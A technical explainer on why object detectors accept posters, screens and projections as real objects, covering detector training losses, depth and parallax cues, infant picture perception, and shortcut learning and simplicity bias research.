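# Why object detectors accept pictures of objects as real, and how the gap in their training data is measured and filled

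## What detectors do with pictures of objects, and the usual explanation

An object detector is a computer vision model that finds and names things in images. It takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class, such as "person" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to warn of pedestrians and read road signs, and search tools use them to find images in collections. Most detectors learn from photographs on which people have marked the correct boxes and classes.

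Detectors also put boxes on pictures of things. *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) shows a detector from the widely used R-CNN family boxing the people on a billboard as pedestrians, and another detector, built on the ResNet network, doing the same with people in an advertisement on a bus. *PointVLA* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists deception by photographs among the weaknesses of robot controllers that work from flat colour images. To test for it, the researchers replaced a real laundry detergent bottle on a conveyor belt with a screen showing a photograph of one. An onlooker can see that it is a picture, but from the robot's overhead camera it looks much like the real bottle.

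A common explanation is that the training data included real objects but no pictures marked as pictures, so the detector never learned to tell them apart. Judging that explanation requires some knowledge of how detectors learn and how researchers count the detectors' mistakes.

### What a detector learns from, and how to count its errors

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a design that is still a reference point. A stack of network layers turns the image into a coarse grid of features, typically with about 2,400 positions. At each position the network places nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three proportions, which gives more than 20,000 candidates per image. For each candidate, it estimates the probability that the box holds an object of interest and adjusts the box to fit. A second stage classifies the promising candidates and refines their positions.

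Training needs a right answer for each candidate, and the annotators' boxes supply it. The measure is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An anchor that overlaps an annotated box by more than 0.7 is positive, meaning that training treats it as the object. So is the anchor that fits a given box best. Any other anchor that overlaps every annotated box by less than 0.3 is negative, or background. The anchors in between play no part. Training then minimises this loss:

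$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{A} \sum_i C(q_i, y_i) + \frac{w}{B} \sum_i y_i \, R(b_i, g_i)$$

$q_i$ is the network's predicted probability that anchor $i$ holds an object, and $y_i$ is the correct label, 1 for a positive anchor and 0 for a negative one. The classification term $C$ grows when the two disagree. The box term $R$ compares the predicted box $b_i$ with the annotated box $g_i$, and the factor $y_i$ makes it zero for negative anchors. The constants $A$, $B$ and $w$ only set the balance between the two terms.

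The formula has no term for whether the thing in the box is solid, alive or actually there, so that information has to come from the labels. If annotators box a woman on a poster as a person, training treats her exactly like a woman on the pavement. If they draw no box on the poster, its anchors count as background.

Annotators can also mark a region as ignored, which excludes it from the loss and usually from the score. They first used this label for doubtful areas, such as crowds where nobody can tell one person from the next. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *CityPersons*, found that treating such areas as background gave the detector confusing examples. Excluding them from training lowered the rate of missed pedestrians by 1.33 percentage points on an established benchmark.

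Most background, such as sky, road or wall, is easy for a detector to reject. A hard negative is a background region that looks enough like the object to cause a confident false detection. Some training methods find hard negatives by selecting the background boxes with the largest loss.

Detector architectures have changed since 2015, but each prediction still consists of a classification score and a box. This is also true of the newer family of detectors that *OV-DEIM* (2026) extends, which predict the whole set of objects directly.

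Two numbers describe most of what can go wrong. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, define them for a chosen confidence threshold $c$, below which they discard all detections:

$$\text{miss rate}(c) = \frac{fn(c)}{tp(c) + fn(c)} \qquad \text{false positives per image}(c) = \frac{fp(c)}{\text{number of images}}$$

A true positive ($tp$) is a detection that overlaps a real, annotated object by more than 0.5. A false negative ($fn$) is an object that no detection matches, and a false positive ($fp$) is a detection that matches no object. Lowering the threshold keeps more detections, which tends to reduce false negatives and add false positives.

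Suppose a detector is run on 100 street images containing 200 pedestrians. It finds 180 of them and draws 30 boxes on other things, so its miss rate is 10 percent and it makes 0.3 false positives per image. If 10 of those 30 boxes are on posters, a benchmark that ignores posters would give 0.2 false positives per image for the same output.

In practice, the number of false detections per image varies widely. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) reports tests on forest images with no people in them. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector GLIP, which had not been trained on such scenes, produced about 21 false "person" boxes per image. Some of the high-scoring false detections in these tests fell on small objects on the forest floor, so pictures of people are only one of several sources of false person detections.

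### What counts as a depiction

A depiction is a picture that forms part of the scene in front of the camera. It may be a print (such as a poster or the side of an advertising van), an image on a screen, a projection, or a painting such as a mural. A print reflects the light around it, while a screen emits its own light, and its image can change from one video frame to the next. A projection takes on the texture of the surface it falls on. A painting may look little like a photograph.

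Research on cars uses a narrower term, "phantom". *Phantom of the ADAS*, by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, defines a phantom as a depthless visual object projected or displayed to deceive an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS). In later work on print advertisements, Nassi and colleagues widened the term to any two-dimensional representation meant to deceive such a system. An ordinary bus advertisement isn't a phantom under either definition because it isn't meant to deceive, but a detector can still draw boxes around the people on it.

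Reflections differ from pictures because a reflection shows a real object nearby. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) builds a test around this fact. In one of its images, five cats are visible but there are only four animals, because one cat appears both directly and in a mirror. Of the 651 sets of questions in the test, 475 involve at least one object visible only in a reflection or through glass. A system that discarded every reflection would therefore lose real objects along with the duplicates. The best of 40 current models that answer questions about images answered every question correctly in 13.36 percent of the sets, compared with about 96 percent for people.

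Mannequins and statues have a person's shape and volume, so no test of flatness will catch them. Dataset builders still often group them with pictures. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) has a "Depiction" label for cartoons, drawings and statues, and Zhang and colleagues group posters, statues, mannequins and reflections as "fake humans". Counts of depictions from different datasets can therefore refer to different things.

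Flatness has a second weakness as a test. It separates a pedestrian from a poster of one, but it can't separate a real stop sign from a picture of one, because both surfaces are flat. The sign's surroundings may help, since a real sign usually stands on a pole some way in front of whatever is behind it, while a sign in an advertisement lies in the same plane as the rest of the advertisement. But the real sign is real because a road authority put it there for drivers to obey, which is a fact about its function.

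### The explanation from training data

Nassi and colleagues insist that phantoms are not bugs. No programming slip lets them in, and no extra "if" statement would keep them out. The fault, in their view, lies in models "not trained to distinguish between real and fake objects". Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A depiction shares its outline, edges and colours with the object it shows, and a detector works by matching such features.
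2. The training set held real objects, and no depictions labelled as depictions.
3. Training teaches a detector only those distinctions that lower its loss on the training set.
4. So the detector has no reason to reject depictions, although people reject them easily.

The third step, a claim about how networks learn, often goes unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The second step is about what datasets contain, which anyone with access to the images and the labelling rules can check.

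The first step holds better for some pictures than for others. Colour may matter less than that step suggests. Nassi and colleagues made a faint traffic sign by slightly reducing the green in a grey background, and a version of Faster R-CNN still classified it as a traffic sign, so shape was enough. But detectors begin to fail when a picture leaves out more detail. *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on 6,782 images from the web, including paintings, cartoons and sketches. It scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects, placing the boxes well and avoiding false ones. A standard Faster R-CNN scored 37.4 on ordinary photographs, 23.3 on paintings, 13.9 on cartoons and 9.8 on sketches. On real objects in rain, snow or fog it scored 25.1, only slightly better than on paintings. The score reflects several kinds of difficulty,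 so it doesn't directly measure how often the detector accepts a painted object. Still, the ordering suggests that the argument applies best to posters and screens showing photographs, and less well to line drawings.

The argument also explains only the detector's output. A car that brakes for a projected pedestrian has combined that output with readings from other sensors and applied rules about what to do when they conflict. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla's cars follow a "better safe than sorry" policy, treating a visible figure as an obstacle even when radar and ultrasonic sensors find nothing there. If they are right, the car slowed down because of this policy, and the training data explain only why the camera system reported a person.

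### When accepting a picture is a mistake

*COCO-O* treats low scores on paintings and sketches as a failure. Its annotators drew boxes around painted dogs and tattooed birds and labelled them as dogs and birds, so a detector that misses them loses points. Earlier research also aimed to detect depicted objects. In *Detecting People in Artwork with CNNs*, Westlake, Cai and Hall (2016) argue that "a dog is a dog whether photographed, painted in oils" or drawn in the sand. They give the example of image search, where a system that recognises objects only in photographs will return only photographs. They collected pictures in 43 styles, from photographs and cartoons to cubism, and trained a network to find the people in them. It reached 58 percent average precision, compared with 45 percent for the best earlier result.

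Researchers call the task of recognizing objects in both photographs and art the cross-depiction problem. *The Cross-Depiction Problem* (2015) found that every recognition method it tested got worse when trained on photographs and tested on art. Detectors later improved enough that *Algorithmic Ways of Seeing* (2024) considered them practical for exploring art collections. A museum visitor who searches a collection for boats wants to find painted ones, so a detector trained to reject pictures would be useless for that search.

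A car should not brake for a painted boat or a painted pedestrian. In EuroCity Persons, whose images come from a camera behind a windscreen, Braun and colleagues count a box on a poster as an error "due to application considerations". They add that a more lenient policy would be easy to apply, because their annotators marked posters and reflections as a separate class. In CityPersons, which also consists of street scenes, Zhang and colleagues place posters in ignored regions, where detections do not affect the score. A box around the same painted figure would therefore count as correct in *COCO-O*, as an error in EuroCity Persons and as neither in CityPersons.

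Part of the conflict comes from the form of the output. In a written description, someone can mention "a picture of a cat" without claiming that a cat is present. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026), which concerns models that describe images in words, classifies such mentions as "depictive". A detector with the single class "cat" cannot distinguish a cat from a picture of one in its output. With a second class for pictured cats, one detector could in principle serve both the museum and the car, if it learned to tell the two classes apart.

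Once we know what counts as a mistake for a given task, we can ask how well a training set prepares a detector for edge cases, the rare situations it must handle correctly. Driving has a long tail, meaning many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Nassi and colleagues describe a Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign, and another that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Neither object was a picture of what the car reported. Pictures can also be edge cases, depending on the task. A mural of a crowd beside a junction is an edge case for a car but ordinary material for an art search.

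Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations for which a dataset holds enough examples. For example, four kinds of depiction (print, screen, projection and painting), three classes of object (person, car and road sign) and two times of day (day and night) give 24 situations. If 50 labelled examples count as enough, and a dataset has at least that many for each of six situations, its coverage is 25 percent. The figure depends on which situations are listed and on the threshold chosen. It has little to do with the dataset's size. A dataset with 10,000 billboard pedestrians, all photographed by day, covers only one of the 24 situations.

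## How people tell a picture from a thing, and which of those cues reach a camera

Training can only teach a detector to use cues that its input contains, where a cue is a measurable property that helps to tell a depiction from a real object. People get cues from having two eyes, from moving around and from the look of the scene, while most detectors get one image from one camera. This limits the explanation from training data, which implies that suitable examples would have taught detectors to reject pictures as people do.

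| Cue | How a depiction differs | What a camera system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Binocular disparity | Two viewpoints show one flat surface | A second camera |
| Motion parallax | Everything in the picture moves as one surface | Several frames from a moving camera |
| Focus | Every part of the picture lies at about the same distance | One frame at close range; several focus settings help |
| Frame | The scene stops at an edge or a bezel | One frame that includes the edge |
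| Surface texture | Paper, brick or screen pixels show through | One frame with enough resolution |
| Lighting or glow | Shadows disagree with the street, or the surface emits light | One frame; flicker needs several |
| Implausible size | The figure is too large or small for its distance | One frame and an estimate of distance |
| Place in the scene | The figure is on a billboard or the side of a bus | One frame that includes the surroundings |

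GhostBusters, a second model that Nassi and colleagues built to check a detector's output, uses light, context, surface and depth.

### Cues within one frame

How much of a cue survives in a single frame depends on distance. In the simplest model of a camera, a point $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres ahead appears $x$ pixels from the centre of the image:

$$x = \frac{fX}{Z}$$

Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels, and heights work the same way. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one pixel covers 2 cm of a surface 20 m away. At that distance, paper grain and printing dots are far too fine to show, and the lamps of an outdoor video screen, which may be a centimetre apart, blur together. The rows of brick under a mural, each about 7.5 cm high, span nearly four pixels and may be visible. At 2 m, one pixel covers 2 mm, so a camera above a robot's workbench can record texture that a car's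 camera misses.

The edge of a poster is large enough to show at 20 m if it is within the image. But windows and doorways also put a border around real people, so a border alone doesn't distinguish a picture of a person from a real one.

A photograph keeps the lighting it was taken in. If the shadows on a pictured face fall to the left and those in the street fall to the right, a camera captures the mismatch in a single frame. On an overcast day, the street has few clear shadows to compare. At night, a screen is often brighter than anything under the street lamps. A projector can only add light, so no part of a projected figure can be darker than the road or wall would be without the projection.

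Size is ambiguous without distance. A person 1.7 m tall at 20 m is 85 pixels high, and so is a figure 3.4 m tall at 40 m. *Naturalistic Object Representations Depend on Distance and Size Cues* (Fairchild, Holler and colleagues, 2024) describes this ambiguity as a general property of the pictures used in vision research. In a street, the ground can help. If the road is flat and the camera is 1.5 m up, the horizon crosses every person standing on the road 1.5 m above their feet, so the person at 20 m extends from 75 pixels below the horizon to 10 pixels above it. A billboard figure wholly above the horizon can't be someone standing on that road, although a real person on a balcony would also appear there. A life-size poster in a bus shelter passes this test, and its location doesn't rule out a real person because people also stand in bus shelters.

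Focus helps mainly at close range, where the near and far parts of a real object blur by different amounts. It is of little use to cameras on cars. A camera with a 6 mm f/2 lens and pixels 6 micrometres wide has the 1,000-pixel focal length used here. When focused at 3 m, it blurs everything from 1.5 m to the horizon by at most about one pixel.

### Cues that need a second view

When a camera moves, nearby things shift further across the image than distant ones. This is motion parallax. Suppose a person stands 20 m ahead of a car and 2 m to the side. By the formula above, the person appears at pixel 100. So does a point on a building 40 m ahead and 4 m to the side. The car then advances 2 m:

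$$x_{\text{person}} = \frac{1000 \times 2}{18} = 111.1 \qquad x_{\text{building}} = \frac{1000 \times 4}{38} = 105.3$$

The two points started at the same pixel and are now almost 6 pixels apart. If a poster 20 m ahead showed both the person and the building, the two points would move to pixel 111.1 and stay together.

Differences in depth across the body give a much weaker signal. A point 0.3 m further away, also starting at pixel 100, moves to 110.9, only about 0.2 pixels short of the rest of the person. Errors in estimating the camera's motion can easily hide that difference. In tests on real photographs, *Less Than Meets the Eye* (Karim, Samin and colleagues, 2026) aligned pairs of frames with a median error of 0.80 pixels. The useful comparison is therefore between the object and its background.

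That comparison has exceptions. When the viewpoint moves, a person leaning against a wall appears to move with the wall, much as a poster would, and a life-size cardboard cut-out in the open appears to move against its background just as a person does.

Driving forward also shifts each point in proportion to its distance from the image centre, so someone standing directly in the car's path shows the least parallax. If that person's shoulder is 0.25 m from the centre line, it moves from 12.5 to 13.9 pixels from the image centre, while the point on the building behind it moves to 13.2, a gap of only 0.7 pixels.

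A walking pedestrian complicates the measurement. At 36 km/h the car covers 2 m in 0.2 seconds. Someone crossing at 1.4 m per second moves 0.28 m in that time, or about 16 pixels in the image, which is more than the parallax. Walking rules out a printed poster but not a screen, which can show a person walking.

Binocular disparity is the same kind of shift between two eyes or cameras side by side. For cameras $B$ metres apart, a point shifts by $fB/Z$ pixels from one image to the other. At the spacing of human eyes, about 63 mm, the person at 20 m shifts by 3.2 pixels and the building at 40 m by 1.6. For a toy 5 cm deep and 50 cm away, the shifts of the front and back differ by 11.5 pixels. A closely spaced pair of cameras therefore suits a robot arm better than a car. Cars have room for a wider pair, and some carry radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light).

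### How people learn about pictures

Infants can tell objects from pictures at an early age. *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information*, a review of picture-book research, describes evidence that newborns clearly prefer a complex object to a photograph of it. In *Distinct Visual Processing of Real Objects and Pictures of Those Objects*, Gerhard, Culham and Schwarzer (2016) tested 120 infants aged seven or nine months. Each infant repeatedly saw either a toy or a photograph matched to it in size, viewpoint and lighting, always out of reach. At first, the infants looked longer at toys than at photographs. When the toy and its photograph later appeared side by side, the infants preferred the toy, even if they had already seen it repeatedly.

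Yet *Grasping the Nature of Pictures* (DeLoache and colleagues, 1998) found that nine-month-olds in the United States and the Ivory Coast touched pictured objects and even tried to pick them up off the page. *Video Verité* (Troseth and Pierroutsakos, 2003) found similar behaviour towards objects on a video screen. At 15 and 19 months, children grabbed less and pointed more. According to *The Origins of Pictorial Competence*, people can perceive a picture accurately without experience but need experience to understand what a picture is, which fits both sets of findings.

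Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that many infants mistake pictures for objects. Ziemer, Plumert and Pick (2012), in *To Grasp or Not to Grasp*, gave nine-month-olds realistic photographs, coloured outlines, abstract blobs and blank pages. The infants grasped more at the photographs than at the other sheets, but just 24 percent of them grasped only at photographs.

Touch could have affected those results, since paper feels flat. In *A Picture You Can Handle*, Ziemer and Snyder (2016) therefore placed toys, photographs and tablet images under a clear plastic sheet. Their 20 infants, aged seven to ten months, made grasping movements on 38 percent of trials with toys, 12 percent with photographs and 7 percent with tablet images. The remaining contact with pictures may be exploration. Ziemer and Snyder note that infants in the earlier video research showed little surprise or frustration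 when they couldn't pick up an image.

Their review also covers experiments in which infants viewed flat displays with one eye. Depth cues made one display look nearer than another, and the infants tended to reach for it. With both eyes open, they showed no such preference. A single camera, like an infant using one eye, has only one view of the scene.

Adults' brains also respond differently to pictures and objects. Gerhard and colleagues describe a brain-imaging experiment in which adults saw pairs of repeated or different items. Repeating a picture weakened the response in many areas involved in recognising objects, but repeating a real object had little or no such effect. The overall response to pictures and objects was similar.

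People may respond differently to objects and pictures partly because they can act on objects. In another experiment that Gerhard and colleagues describe, people bid about 50 percent more for food and trinkets in front of them than for the same kinds of items in photographs. A transparent barrier removed the difference, although it left binocular depth cues unchanged. Being able to reach the items seems to have mattered more than seeing their depth. Snow and Culham, in *The Treachery of Images*, also identify the possibility of action as a key factor.

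### When a picture and a scene give the same image

The image from a single stationary camera depends only on the light that reaches the lens. If a picture sends the lens the same light as a real scene would, the two images are identical, and a detector that works from the image alone must give both the same answer, however much training it has had.

When real people and pictures of people produce identical images, more training data can only show which answer is right more often. If 95 of every 100 such images come from real people and five from pictures, a detector is most accurate when it always answers "real". It is then right 95 percent of the time and accepts all five pictures.

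Karim and colleagues tested this limit in simulated scenes. Each scene had a version with real depth, one on a display and one in a mirror, and the camera's first views of them matched to within a tiny fraction of a pixel. A classifier given only that view performed at chance. They then let a system choose one camera movement, either a shift of up to 0.3 m or a turn of up to 10 degrees. With their best selection rule and exact measurements, the system answered for 61 percent of scenes and was always right. It declined to answer for the rest, and no available movement could have settled most of those. Allowing sideways shifts of up to 1 m raised the share of scenes that some movement could settle from 63 to 73 percent.

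To pass for a real scene in a photograph, a poster would need to hide its edges, reproduce the current light and contain enough detail, and few pictures in a street do all three. Distance makes this easier, since a camera that resolves 2 cm at 20 m won't record smaller flaws. But a person can usually recognise an ordinary billboard from one photograph, so the photograph contains usable cues. The camera's optical limits therefore don't explain why a detector boxes the people on that billboard as real.

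### Whether depth networks see pictures as flat

Some neural networks use a single image to estimate the distance at every pixel. They could give a detector a depth cue without a second camera, but they often don't treat posters as flat. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) introduced a test set of 26 scenes with flat patterns that look like holes in walls or floors, or like transparent surfaces, and found that these patterns easily fool single-image methods.

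Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, ran a larger comparison. Their 617 test frames, from 72 real scenes, show paintings on walls and floors, printed pictures, and videos playing on screens. They recorded the true distances with a lidar-based depth camera, converted each method's estimates into disparities, and counted the pixels whose disparity was off by more than 2.

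Depth Anything V2, a widely used single-image network, was off by more than 2 for 61 percent of pixels. Four methods that match points between a left and a right image were off by that much for 23 to 25 percent. A second image helped DUSt3R and VGGT less. These networks, which combine matching with patterns learned from large image collections, were off by more than 2 for about 53 percent of pixels. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards single-image cues.

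Karim and colleagues tested twelve single-image networks on 404 photographs from the same benchmark. They counted a network as fooled when its typical error inside the picture was larger than its error outside it. The networks were fooled in 33.4 percent of cases overall, with rates of 59 percent for posters, 47 percent for printed sheets and about 12 percent for monitors. The rate for monitors was almost the same when the monitor filled the image, so a visible frame doesn't explain the better result. When the monitor filled the image, the rate for individual networks ranged from 0 to 97 percent.

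Camera movement reduced the errors. For each region, the researchers' system predicted how the image should change if the depicted depth was real and how it should change if the surface was a flat panel. It then kept the assumption that better fitted the second photograph, which applies the parallax comparison to a whole region. The typical movement, a 0.2 m shift with a 22-degree turn, cut the median error in the surface's distance from 4.35 to 2.98 percent. Where the two assumptions gave clearly different distances, the system correctly chose the panel 64 percent of the time, and in every mistake it took a panel for real depth.

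A fixed pair of cameras 63 mm apart was less useful. In about 70 percent of cases the two predictions were too similar for the system to give a result. When it did give one, it was right for 64 to 73 percent of printed sheets, posters and monitors that took up part of the image. For monitors that filled the image, it was right only 2.5 percent of the time, because it estimated the panel's position from the wall behind it.

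Surroundings also affect the depth that networks estimate from a single image. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, collected 468 images of street art, murals and advertisements that look three-dimensional, and cut four close-up crops from each. In one example, Depth Anything V2 correctly treated a painted stretch of road as flat when given the whole scene, but its estimate contained large obstacles when it was given only the painted part. All the networks in the study produced false relief. The study's score for this error adds up the sharpest bends in the estimated surface, so lower is better. The large version of Depth Anything V2 scored 994.6.

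Nguyen and colleagues then trained that network further on 421 of the scenes, with a loss that penalised bends inside the marked illusions and kept the original estimates elsewhere. The score fell to 58.6. On Yao and colleagues' test images, which were not used in this training, the share of pixels off by more than 2 fell from 61 to 27 percent, close to the results of stereo matching. General performance suffered little. On a separate test of which of two points is nearer, the network was right 96.1 percent of the time, compared with 97.1 percent for a version trained without that penalty.

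The retrained network still works from one image, so it must have learned from its training examples to use cues within that image. This supports the training-data explanation, at least for depth estimation. The network may also have learned to flatten anything that resembles street art, including real relief. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the network on potholes, kerbs or speed bumps.

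## Why training on real objects leaves those cues unused

A network can learn cues to flatness from single images, but detectors trained in the usual way still draw boxes around the people on billboards. This is partly because the training loss falls as a detector learns to separate people from background. Once it can do that by appearance alone, other cues can reduce the loss very little.

### How training sets the weight of a cue

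For classification, training minimises a sum over the set $S$ of regions that it samples from the images:

$$L = -\sum_{i \in S} \left[\, y_i \log q_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-q_i) \,\right]$$

As before, $y_i$ is the label and $q_i$ the predicted probability. In a simplified detector, $q_i$ comes from a weighted sum of cues:

$$q_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}, \qquad z_i = w_0 + \sum_k w_k x_{ik}$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is the strength of cue $k$ in region $i$, $w_k$ is the cue's weight, and $w_0$ is a constant offset. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient for each weight:

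$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \sum_{i \in S} (q_i - y_i)\, x_{ik}$$

Training moves each weight a small step against its gradient. The residual, $q_i - y_i$, is the predicted probability minus the label. If a region shows a real person and the detector gives it a probability of 0.6, the residual is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so training on that region raises the weight of every cue present in it.

Suppose 1,000 regions hold real people, each with a depth cue of strength 1. While the detector gives each region a probability of $q_i = 0.5$, those regions contribute −500 to the gradient for the depth weight. Once appearance alone has raised $q_i$ to 0.9933, they contribute −6.7, and at 0.99995 only −0.05. A real detector computes its cues in earlier layers, but the same residuals multiply the gradients of those layers, so training also does less to develop a depth cue as $q_i$ approaches 1.

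Early in training, both cues gain weight, but the stronger one gains more. If appearance has strength 1 in every person and depth only 0.1, training on examples of people raises the appearance weight 10 times as much as the depth weight. Each cue adds its weight times its strength to the score, so appearance adds 100 times as much as depth. A poster of a person, which has no depth, would therefore lose only about 1 percent of what the two cues add to a real person's score. Training on background regions that have depth, such as trees and parked cars, makes the depth weight even smaller.

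*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this effect. The theorem covers a simplified network that sorts examples into two classes using two features of unequal strength, whose learning is linked. If the stronger feature is made even stronger, the trained network responds less to the weaker one. The paper also describes a small network trained on two curved groups of points. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both coordinates. When they were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, it used only the horizontal one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisation methods did not change this, but a penalty on the size of the network's output scores did.

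### Two rules that fit the same data

A training set might contain 100,000 regions, of which 1,000 show real people and 99,000 show background that doesn't look like people. Rule A accepts anything that looks like a person, and Rule B also requires it to have depth. Both rules classify every region correctly, so the data give no reason to prefer one over the other.

Now add ten posters of people. The result depends on their label:

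| Label on the ten posters | Errors by rule A | Errors by rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 10 | 0 |
| Person | 0 | 10 |
| Ignored | 0 | 0 |

If the posters are labelled as background, B, which rejects them, makes ten fewer errors than A, a difference of only 0.01 percent of the regions. If they are labelled as people, A has the same small advantage, and a detector that rejected posters would score worse on its own training data. If training ignores the posters, A and B remain tied. Adding pictures to a dataset therefore helps only if they are labelled as background, and datasets differ in how they label them.

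The error rate understates how much ten posters labelled as background affect training, because the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a detector following rule A gives a probability of 0.99 to everything that looks like a person and 0.0001 to everything else, the ten posters account for about 70 percent of the total loss. A training method that selects hard negatives would repeatedly select them.

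The posters raise the depth weight only indirectly. Their depth value is zero, so they add nothing to that weight's gradient. They lower the weight on appearance, which makes the detector less certain about real people. The residuals for those people then grow and raise the depth weight. This works only if the network has some measure of depth, and training may instead take the easier route of memorising the ten posters.

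### Why training tends to settle on appearance

A shortcut is a rule that fits the training data but relies on a feature that stops predicting the right answer when the data change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A network with three fully connected layers did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. The network had learned to classify by location, although shape or the number of white pixels would have fitted the training data equally well.

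The outcome also depended on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned that shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position. They add that which rule counts as intended depends on what people expect. Rule A is a shortcut for a car but the intended rule for someone searching an art collection.

When several rules fit equally well, chance can affect which one a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score alike on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained the same network, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights,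 differed between runs. Accuracy averaged 75.9 percent on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

If chance alone decided whether a detector learned rule A or rule B, some detectors would accept posters and others would reject them. Research on simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules, gives a reason to expect rule A more often, because rule B is rule A with an added test for depth.

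In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this tendency with images made of two small pictures, one above the other. One class had a handwritten 0 above a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard networks classified the images perfectly. When the researchers swapped the vehicles at random, the networks' outputs hardly changed, but when they swapped the digits, accuracy fell to chance. One of the networks reached 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so it was able to learn the harder vehicle cue but did not do so when the digits were present.

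The digit images are artificial. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers lack a general definition of a feature, so they turn to datasets where features are easy to separate. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) studies larger models and measures how strongly their output responds to coarse and fine detail in natural images. It finds that different tasks benefit from different amounts of simplicity bias, so the bias is not always harmful.

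These accounts lead to different predictions about posters. If the outcome of the tie depends mostly on chance, detectors trained with different random seeds should differ widely in how many posters they accept. If simplicity bias is strong, nearly all of them should accept most posters. Training one detector many times, as D'Amour and colleagues did with their classifier, would show which prediction is more accurate.

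### How many counterexamples it takes

Labelled posters are evidence for rule B, but a network can fit them without learning the rule. Shah and colleagues trained small networks on data with one simple cue that was right at most 95 percent of the time and many complex cues that were always right. The networks relied only on the simple cue and scored about 95 percent on new data. They scored at least 98 percent on the training data, so they must have fitted many of the examples where the simple cue was wrong without learning the complex cues. Without the simple cue, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100 percent.

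*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The networks could take a shortcut by checking only whether the largest number was odd or even. When this shortcut gave the right answer for 90 percent of the training examples, 23 of 30 two-layer networks correctly classified every example in a test where it always failed. When it was right only half the time, and so carried no information, none of the 30 did.

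Chou and Hoang's explanation uses the same gradient. Once a network has learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it have residuals near zero. In their experiment, the exceptions were only a tenth of the data but then produced about 9 to 17 times as much gradient as the rest. Larger networks could learn the true rule from that gradient. Of 30 networks with one layer and one attention unit, none learned it at the 90 percent setting, although ten did at 50 percent. In the poster example, the exceptions make up about 1 percent of the regions that look like people, compared with 10 percent of the data in this experiment.

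Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to estimate when a network will switch rules. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{bits to describe the rule} + \text{bits to encode the labels given the rule}$$

Describing the rule takes a fixed number of bits, while the number needed for the labels grows with the number of examples. A complex rule becomes worthwhile only when it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the description. To test this, the researchers trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below five, with the digit's colour as a simple but unreliable cue. Across this and related tests, the amount of data at which networks switched cues had a correlation of 0.976 with the theory's prediction.

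The same calculation applies to the posters. With ten of them labelled as background, rule A can do no better than give a probability of 1,000/1,010, about 0.99, to everything that looks like a person. Encoding the labels then takes about 81 bits more than under rule B, which gets them all right. If rule B itself takes 1,000 bits more to describe than rule A, it gives the shorter total description only once there are about 300 posters. With very few examples, memorising them may take fewer bits than using either rule.

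The number of extra bits rule B needs depends on what the network already knows. Marty and colleagues point out that pretraining, in which a network learns from other images first, can reduce the number of bits a complex rule needs. If pretraining had already supplied most of the depth cue, so that B needed only 50 extra bits, ten posters would be enough. Nobody knows how many bits such a cue really needs in a detector, so these numbers show only why no fixed number of posters is always enough.

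More data doesn't always help either. In another test by Marty and colleagues, each image also contained a small pattern that was complicated to learn but highly predictive in the training data. With enough examples, networks switched from using the digit's shape to using the pattern, a cue that would fail wherever the patterns changed. By the same logic, a detector trained on many posters from one city might learn to identify posters by the local bus shelters.

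### What is known about the features detectors use

The training-data explanation assumes that detectors work by matching features. Much of the evidence about which features networks use comes from classifiers, which assign one class to a whole image, and that evidence has changed over time.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced a test of 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually identified the objects by shape, while convolutional networks (CNNs) usually identified them by texture. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), a review, found that newer networks relied more on shape but were still more biased towards texture than people were.

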